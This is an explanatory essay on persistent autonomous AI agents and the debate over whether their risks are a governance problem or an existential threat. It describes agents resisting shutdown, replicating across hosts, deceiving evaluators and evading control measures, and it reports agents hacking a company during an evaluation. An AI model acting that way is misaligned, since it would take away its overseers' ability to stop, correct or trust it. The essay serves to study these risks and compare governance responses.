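# Persistent Autonomous AI Systems: A Governance Problem or an Existential Threat?

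## What are persistent autonomous AI systems, and what is disputed about their risks?

A persistent autonomous AI system is software, built around an AI model, that keeps working towards a goal over a long period with little or no human direction. It reads and writes files, sends messages, runs programs and sometimes spends money. It has no body, so it can affect the physical world only through machines and people it reaches over a network. Weak versions are in everyday use in 2026. A strong version would pay its own running costs and keep operating after its makers had lost interest, but nobody has yet shown one working.

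Researchers disagree about what kind of danger these systems pose. Some see a governance problem that comes mainly from how people build, deploy, own and regulate AI, and they would reduce the danger by changing those practices. Others see an existential threat and think people should treat these systems first as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Researchers disagree partly about the risks themselves and partly because of how they use the terms.

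### From a language model to an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text, produces more text, and then stops. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer describing models that are not answering a prompt as "kind of dead". Any persistence has to come from the ordinary program around the model.

That program runs in a loop. It sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text, which may be a plan or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or somebody stops the process. To keep information between runs, the program saves notes to a file and feeds them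 back later, which engineers call memory. A model connected to tools in this way is an AI agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's usual components as memory, planning, tool use, collaboration with other agents, and a profile that defines the agent's role.

OpenClaw is a good example because its design is simple. Mazouchi's *OpenClaw* dates this free, open-source agent by Peter Steinberger to November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and communicates through ordinary messaging apps. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account, divides it into written instructions, a connector to services such as email and calendars, and a timer. The instructions are in seven text files, one of which holds the long-term memory. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer runs the model every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything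 needs attention. OpenClaw's template for the agent's instructions lists tasks it may do without asking, such as reorganising its memory files or saving its own changes to a project, and tells it to keep quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent. The agent seems continuously present to its owner, but it is a long series of short model calls connected by stored files.

People call an agent "persistent" in at least three senses, and a good deal depends on which one they mean.

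- **Long tasks.** An agent may work on a single job for hours or days. Qu and colleagues cite a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) of 100,000 lines with little human guidance. The weak point is that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through everything that follows.
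- **Memory between sessions.** An agent may end one session and take up the next with its notes intact, as OpenClaw does.
- **No sponsor.** An agent may go on running although no human pays for it or oversees it.

A system can easily be persistent in one of these senses without the others. The compiler project had an end, and OpenClaw can remember its owner's habits for years while the owner pays for every model call. In both cases somebody can stop the agent by switching off a computer or cancelling an account. Only persistence without a sponsor removes that option, and this sense worries people most.

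### Self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues gave this strong kind of persistence a name and a definition in April 2026. A self-sovereign agent, in their terms, is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
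- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing power to keep itself running, with no fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as its surroundings change.

The definition requires neither superhuman intelligence nor consciousness. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue goals a developer has set and do not rewrite those goals. A program with the objective of earning money and staying online would qualify.

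They treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide the path to it into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out tasks of many steps with accounts, computers and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, with expected revenue that at least covers its running costs | The host shuts down the machine it runs on, whatever its balance |
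| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume there | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise, test and deploy its own code and strategies | No single company or authority can do it alone |

The levels are ordered partly for convenience. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without earning money, so an agent that stole its computing power could reach something like Level 3 while skipping Level 2. Still, the right-hand column is useful because it shows what a human would have to do about each level.

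The paper discusses OpenClaw without assigning it a level, but the criteria put it at Level 1 because the owner supplies the computer, accounts and money, and can stop it by closing the program. Some users have had it trade or do freelance work, which is an attempt at Level 2. Qu and colleagues find little evidence that any agent can support itself for long in realistic conditions.

Truth Terminal is a harder case because it came to hold millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, created this chatbot in 2024 by further training Meta's Llama model on transcripts of his conversations with another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus. It posts on the social network X. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin after it posted requests for funding. In October an anonymous account advertised a new memecoin, a joke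 cryptocurrency, based on one of the bot's recurring themes. The coin's total value passed $1 billion within about a month, and speculators sent large amounts of it to Ayrey and the bot, hoping for publicity. Walker puts the peak value of the bot's holdings at about $50 million in one passage and over $66 million in another, either of which would cover a chatbot's running costs many times over.

Truth Terminal is a Level 1 system with an unusually large budget. Level 2 requires the agent itself to control its funds and buy what it needs, and here people do both. Qu and colleagues call it a partial form of self-sovereign agent and describe it as an autonomous chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which looks too generous. Walker reports that the bot cannot post without Ayrey's input. Before it endorsed the memecoin, Ayrey put the question to the model several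 times, compared the answers and approved the post himself. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he describes selecting among branches of possible output and says he is unsure where the agent is in this process. According to the Daily Dot, he held the log-ins and monitored the account in real time, though he said that he did not post to it himself and had deleted only two posts. He is also setting up a non-profit to own the wallets.

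Ayrey told Walker that full autonomy would be easy to arrange but irresponsible. If Ayrey is right, his scruples explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because posting freely on X is very different from renting servers and keeping accounts.

### Structural risk and existential risk

Analysts have often sorted the harms of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses AI unethically, for instance to automate phishing, while an accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the criminal's act or the machine's failure. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives, competition and institutions around a technology.

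Their test is to imagine that one person had behaved better, for example that the criminal had lost interest or the engineer had been more careful. If the danger would have stayed about the same, because somebody else would have taken the same step, then its causes are structural. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to start the war and widen it, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

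A more recent case is Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, which at first looked like a plain accident. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

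In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author treat structure as a perspective on any risk, so the same event can be partly an accident and partly a structural failure. On their view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk "is structural", but one can ask how much a change of incentives would reduce a particular risk. Part of the argument is about blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

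All three perspectives apply to self-sovereign agents. Someone could launch one to commit fraud, which is misuse. An agent told only to earn money could drift into spam because spam is profitable, which its developer might never have foreseen. Developers who are neither malicious nor careless may also have a financial reason to build such agents. Platforms suspend accounts and restrict access, and Qu and colleagues argue that a developer whose agent depends on no single platform can expect steadier returns. If they are right, one developer's restraint will not change much.

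Existential risk, by contrast, is defined by its outcome, whatever the cause. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the term to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He contrasted these with global disasters he thought humanity could endure, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

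Both definitions depend on whether humanity could recover. They might exclude a disaster that killed many millions but would include a world in which everyone survived under permanent and stifling control. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define the catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value. The choice could matter for AI because people might be able in principle to take back control from a network of AI systems but almost certainly never do so. In that case, their potential would arguably be intact, but the expected value of their future would have collapsed.

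### A cause, a remedy and a severity

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) uses the term for both the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI and the policy and research efforts to make it go well. "Governance" can therefore refer to the source of a problem or its remedy, while "existential" describes how bad the outcome would be, so a risk can be both a governance problem and an existential threat.

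In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a mainstream habit of separating existential risks from ethical and social ones by scope and severity, as if they were different subjects. One of her examples is AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in a 2023 interview that his concerns were different from those of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh also finds four uses of the word "risk", which adds to the confusion: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause. Two people can agree that an AI takeover would be an existential event, but if they assign it different probabilities, their estimates of the expected harm can differ by billions of lives.

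Sorting a few cases by main cause and by severity shows that the labels are independent.

| Main cause | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Limited or recoverable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, incentives or institutions | Competitors hand over more and more control to AI systems in order to keep up, until people cannot take it back | Uber's engineers switch off an emergency brake under commercial pressure, and the car kills someone |
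| Technical error | A developer gives a superintelligent system a badly chosen goal, and the system destroys humanity in pursuing it | An agent makes a small mistake early in a long task and delivers faulty work |

The gradual handover comes from scenarios Whittlestone discusses, which don't require anyone to be malicious or incompetent. The badly chosen goal comes from Bostrom, as quoted by Kasirzadeh. The left-hand column is all conjecture, while everything in the right-hand column has happened, so the argument about severity, unlike the one about causes, has to rely on reasoning and indirect evidence.

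Good institutions could reduce the risk in all four cells, but that doesn't make bad institutions the main cause in all four. A defender of the governance framing could object that the bottom row is empty, because a competent regulator would have demanded tests before anyone switched the system on. But if nobody yet knows how to give a very capable system a safe goal, a careful developer under sensible rules could fail too, unless the rules forbade building the system at all.

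The remaining dispute about causes is whether well-governed companies would still lose control of their systems for technical reasons. People also disagree about how severe the outcome could be. Some expect harms that societies can absorb and repair. Others expect irreversible harm, but disagree about whether it would come from a single abrupt event or from many smaller harms adding up. Which risks to address first is a separate question. Someone may accept that a self-sovereign agent could contribute to human extinction, but think the chance is tiny and want legislators to deal with fraud and liability first. Someone else may trace the danger entirely to commercial competition and still conclude that preventing extinction is the most urgent task governments have.

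## Why do some researchers treat the risks as a governance problem?

Some researchers who put governance first doubt that an AI system could ever escape human control in the way the existential framing describes. Others think it could, but see preventing it as mainly a job for companies, regulators and courts. The fullest version of the governance case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and whose effects will depend on how organisations adopt it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI is a minor invention.

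The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied later that year in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its forecasters expect AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, and they think the resulting systems could do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider out of reach.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, so they talk instead about capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Loss of control then takes two steps: more capable systems acquire more power, and powerful systems act against human interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every field, tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step.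 They concentrate on the second and work on alignment, which means trying to give AI systems goals that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. A model might write a brilliant plan for running a bank, but it can't carry out the plan without access to a bank.

They also doubt that AI will do much better than people who use AI. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled humans are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

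The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Since 1980, when professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters, researchers have identified individuals who beat the pundits, and then ways of combining forecasts that beat those individuals. In response to the complaint that nobody can define intelligence, the group cites a 2017 spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though there is no clear answer to whether a long, thin snake is.

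The spoof answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't address the distinction between capability and power. The main disagreement is over whether a very capable system could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. This question hardly arises with today's persistent agents, such as OpenClaw, because their owners give them so much access. Withholding power from AI would mean persuading people to give up a convenience, which is a familiar but difficult governance problem.

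### How quickly AI spreads

The second argument is that society will have time to react. Inventing a method, building a product and getting people to use it are separate stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later ones to take decades. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways their makers don't foresee. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

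Adoption was still shallow outside such sensitive fields when they wrote. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Similarly, factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it.

According to the AI Futures Project, this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest determine the pace of adoption. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having bought anything, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures don't measure how much people rely on the tools. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan, for example, still makes the decision.

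Their other point, which is harder to answer, is that only AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI quickly in their scenario. The companies already use their own newest models and face little regulation, so slow adoption in hospitals would not delay them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not answer the point about the military.

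In May 2026 the two responded to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but not their view of safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explained that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs rather than misuse. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to break into one, so the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

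A self-sovereign agent could likewise rent a server without waiting for anyone else to change how they work. Slow adoption might limit how many machines and institutions the agent could reach, but it wouldn't stop the agent from starting.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before its release, monitors can call in a human when something unusual happens, and a circuit breaker can stop a process when it crosses a set limit. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires, so an agent that handles email might be allowed to write drafts but not send them. Discussions of AI control often go to one of two extremes instead, either relying on the model to make safe decisions by itself or requiring a person to approve everything it does.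 Narayanan and Kapoor think that under constant approval, either the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose alignment, but they think it can't be the main defence against misuse because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A fraudster and a marketer may ask for the same persuasive email. Mail filters and browser warnings work against the fraudster whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on similar defences against an AI that pursued the wrong goal.

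"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. It contrasts both with nuclear war, because no amount of observation will tell us whether a war is coming. The paper also predicts that badly designed systems will fail early. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its makers would shut it down long before anybody put it in charge of something important.

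The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against anything much more capable. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has to check that its employees aren't foreign spies even if its computer security is excellent. It also rejects the category of speculative risk. It argues that the risk of nuclear war before 2050 has no objective probability either, since forecasters on the website Metaculus disagree widely about it, with a quarter of them below 16% and a quarter above 40%. It adds that in early March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required several unproven assumptions.

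The critics are right that the possibility of learning more later is no reason to ignore a danger now. A 2% chance of an asteroid impact, for example, was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. But Narayanan and Kapoor never quite recommend ignoring the danger, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is inferring that recommendation from what they wrote. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad that people were researching them.

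The argument about early failure has a gap, because a system might behave well in tests but badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception. These methods may work, but only if they improve as fast as the models do.

By autumn 2026 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology had become more cautious. Its article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* says that controlling increasingly capable agents is not a solved problem. It calls for more research, tools that put existing research to use, and changes inside companies so that people actually use those tools. It takes the view that control can keep up with enough investment.

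### Is the fear based on a mistake about minds?

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. They mostly question how AI would gain power, but he questions whether the feared system makes sense at all. It usually goes by the name of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine able to do almost any mental task. Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025, finds three connected fallacies behind predictions of doom:

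1. A machine can have a "general" intelligence.
2. A machine that people built would have goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation of its own.
3. Superior powers of calculation would give it unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

The objection to the first resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about superintelligence, and the jumbo jet example is a fair reply to both. A system wouldn't need to be intelligent in every sense to be better than people at the things that matter in a conflict.

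The second fallacy, anthropomorphism, is a real mistake in some popular writing, but the main argument for existential risk doesn't depend on it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable planner could resist being switched off without fearing death or wanting anything in a human sense. Such resistance would be even easier to explain in a self-sovereign agent, because its developer could make staying online one of its goals. Whether trained models plan this way is an empirical question, which Mueller's charge of anthropomorphism doesn't settle. The third fallacy raises the most serious objection to the existential framing, because software depends on machines and people for everything it does in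 the physical world.

In their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a good deal of anthropomorphism in academic writing too. They searched two scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 188 different papers. They reviewed the 81 that dealt mainly with AI and existential risk. Many defined dangerous AI by some inner state such as consciousness. One simply assumed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

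These researchers advise paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society, since any future, catastrophic or not, has to develop out of those conditions. This advice is useful for persistent agents because whether one can last without a sponsor depends on which companies will rent it a server without an identity check, which payment services will accept software as a customer, and who is held responsible for the damage it does. People can investigate all of this today without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

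The review is much weaker evidence about the existential risk itself, because the danger could be real even if the literature on it is poor. Bareis and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed papers, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so they may have missed some of the best arguments. Their search predates the agents of 2025 and 2026.

Some of their political history is also odd. They write that ties between Vice President JD Vance and two investors helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But they describe one of those investors, Truth Terminal's benefactor Marc Andreessen, as a "tech accelerationist", and people who want AI to develop faster don't usually campaign on its dangers.

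### Human weakness and chances to intervene

Many critics of the existential framing have made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where arguments tend to be informal. Swoboda and colleagues rewrote three of the most popular arguments as premises and conclusions to see where they fail. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the group is not neutral, but their method makes the reasoning easy to check.

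One argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses, such as carelessness, greed or believing the hype. Society already has reasons to correct these weaknesses. On this view, doing so would also reduce the existential risk, leaving little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

Swoboda and colleagues think the last step is the weakest, because society can work on both human weaknesses and extreme scenarios, and may have to study the scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter most. They also doubt that human weakness is behind every case. Several research teams might each behave responsibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combined their results. A defender of the argument could reply that failing to coordinate is also a weakness. But by that standard every technological disaster comes down to human weakness,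 and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do. The governance framing has the same problem if every preventable harm counts as a failure of governance.

According to the checkpoints argument, people would have to take several steps before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and they could stop at any of them. They would have to build it, give it control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised stopping at the first step by not building a doomsday computer.

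Swoboda and colleagues reject every checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence has been built. Such a system would also outdo people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the decision not to build it more promising, but that checkpoint requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and every developer to hold back. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The mood has since changed somewhat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier", though his call does not amount to an agreement among developers.

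Part of this rebuttal is true by definition, because anyone who assumes a system can outwit people at everything has already assumed that it will get past the later checkpoints. Self-sovereign agents don't have to be cleverer than a person, and whether they can be shut down is a practical question. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says a shutdown would require tracing the harm to an AI agent, finding the hardware it runs on and the person responsible, and having some means of forcing the hardware off. An agent of modest ability could defeat all of this by running in a data centre in an uncooperative country.

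The checkpoints argument is more useful as a list of safeguards to build than as reassurance. Governments could require hosting companies to keep customer records, for example, or agree with each other on how to handle shutdown requests from abroad, but they would need to do this before an agent started moving between hosts.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics object mainly to the effects of predicting an existential catastrophe. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Others worry that politicians will neglect biased software, invasions of privacy and misinformation while they prepare for a catastrophe that may never come.

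Swoboda and colleagues divide this complaint into four claims about talk of extinction: that it attracts hype and investment, that it lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, that it allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and that it leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether present harms get less attention as a result.

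Some researchers complain that warnings of an AI catastrophe attract investment, give executives influence over regulation, and distract lawmakers from present harms. The weakest part of this complaint is usually its claim about cause. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about regulation, and they did it by playing the risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the complaint predicts.

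The closest thing to a direct measurement of distraction that Swoboda and colleagues cite is a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. He looked at search trends and the funding of AI ethics organisations, and found that interest in present harms had held steady or grown while extinction was in the news. This is some evidence against a large distraction effect, but it can't rule one out. ChatGPT could have increased interest in both, and his figures don't show how much more attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues do expect some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent a takeover. A legislature with time for only one AI bill would also have to choose which risks to address.

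A related accusation is that talk of extinction protects companies from liability. The California bill that Newsom vetoed is a clear counterexample. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a well-known public statement on extinction risk, helped to draft it. According to Bareis and colleagues, who dislike the bill's alarmist language, it would have required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable. Newsom said he vetoed it partly because of the burden on those companies.

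A narrower version of the accusation is more convincing. Saying that an agent "went rogue" draws attention away from the company that failed to contain it. Cybersecurity specialists have mostly blamed the incidents of 2026 on companies that neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor broadly agree, and in AI as Normal Technology they ask policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

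### Who denies the existential risk?

Mueller comes closest to denying the existential threat. If the three ideas he calls fallacies are all fallacies, there is no superintelligence scenario to govern. Bareis and colleagues don't go that far, because they think nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only ask how plausible they are. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* dismisses "p(doom)", the habit of giving a personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Its two authors have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic environmentalism, and they see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But they say software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage, and they want governments to prepare for that.

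Narayanan and Kapoor leave the question open and rank the risk low. In slides that share the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recommends worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", and the essay lists inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the more likely harms. They oppose drastic safety laws but not regulation in general. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

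Others put governance first even though they take the extreme possibilities seriously. The proposal *Radical Optionality* starts from a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years as thoroughly as the industrial revolution did. Because nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, it recommends that governments build the capacity to respond to many outcomes. Joseph, who is more pessimistic, expects large numbers of agents that no one controls or answers for, and studies how people could live alongside them. Neither position depends on AI being harmless, so refuting Mueller would not refute either of them.

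### Predictions that 2026 has tested

Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading too much into a single event in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many people had adopted their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this showed a misunderstanding, since their theory covers decades. The same caution applies to the AI Futures Project, whose window for self-improving AI runs from 2027 to 2035. Still, there is now evidence on some of the claims from both sides.

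The forecast of slow economic change has held up so far. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that in May 2026 Thompson found about average American growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as first-time job seekers, but they don't show a sudden upheaval.

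The evidence on self-improvement is thinner. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 which concludes that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That conclusion rests on two case studies and could go out of date with the next generation of models.

Their prediction about persuasion is difficult to test. They dismissed earlier experiments in which models talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, even a model that raised far more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't prove them wrong. An experiment would have to show that a model could make people act against their own interests, and few ethics committees would approve a realistic one.

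Two other claims in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay have held up badly. The first was that the risks of AI lie mainly in its deployment, and that developers would catch bad behaviour in low-stakes tests. Yet OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had deployed them for a customer, so the test itself caused the harm. The second was that market forces would do the most to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be worth selling. In 2026, however, its authors described the AI companies as still working in a "move fast and break things" style, and called for standards to change that.

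Governments have also prepared less well than Narayanan and Kapoor hoped. In his slides, Narayanan described the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "on track", with work left to do. But by May 2026, he and Kapoor called American policymakers' response underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

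## Why do others treat them as a threat to human survival?

Researchers who focus on the threat to human survival are mostly thinking of systems more capable than today's agents. They fear that such a system could end up with a goal nobody intended, gain power in pursuit of it, and keep that power when people tried to take it back. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out this reasoning as a chain of premises, so critics can say exactly which premise they think is wrong.

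He starts by distinguishing damage that is only hard to clean up, such as contamination from a nuclear accident, from damage caused by something that works against the people cleaning it up. A system that plans might work against them if keeping control would let it achieve more of its goal.

### The argument in six premises

The percentages are Carlsmith's rough probabilities, from 2021, for what might happen by 2070. For each one, he assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

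1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
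5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model lets it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

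This definition avoids some of the objections in the previous section because it doesn't require consciousness or a machine that is better than people at everything. It doesn't mention persistence either, but persistence is part of the argument for expecting such systems to seek power.

### Can a very intelligent system have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal, meaning a goal the system pursues for its own sake. On this view, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to realise that harming people is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a program for suicide chess, a variant in which each player tries to lose. A more intelligent version would be better at losing, but it wouldn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good".

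The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligent machines are likely to be hostile. The objection is fair against anyone whose argument stops at orthogonality. Developers don't pick goals at random, and Carlsmith concedes that intelligence and decent goals might usually go together in the systems they build. The thesis removes one reason for confidence but doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

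Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, have a more basic objection. They think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The claim about control needs general intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth having. Orthogonality needs only instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses of the word. If they use the same sense, at least one premise is false, because a system able to reflect on its goals might change them, while a system without that ability might never escape control.

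A defender can reply that a system can think about a goal without giving it up. It might understand every argument in moral philosophy and use them only to predict what people will do. Critics would need a further argument to show that reflection must change what a system pursues, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether it does so even in humans.

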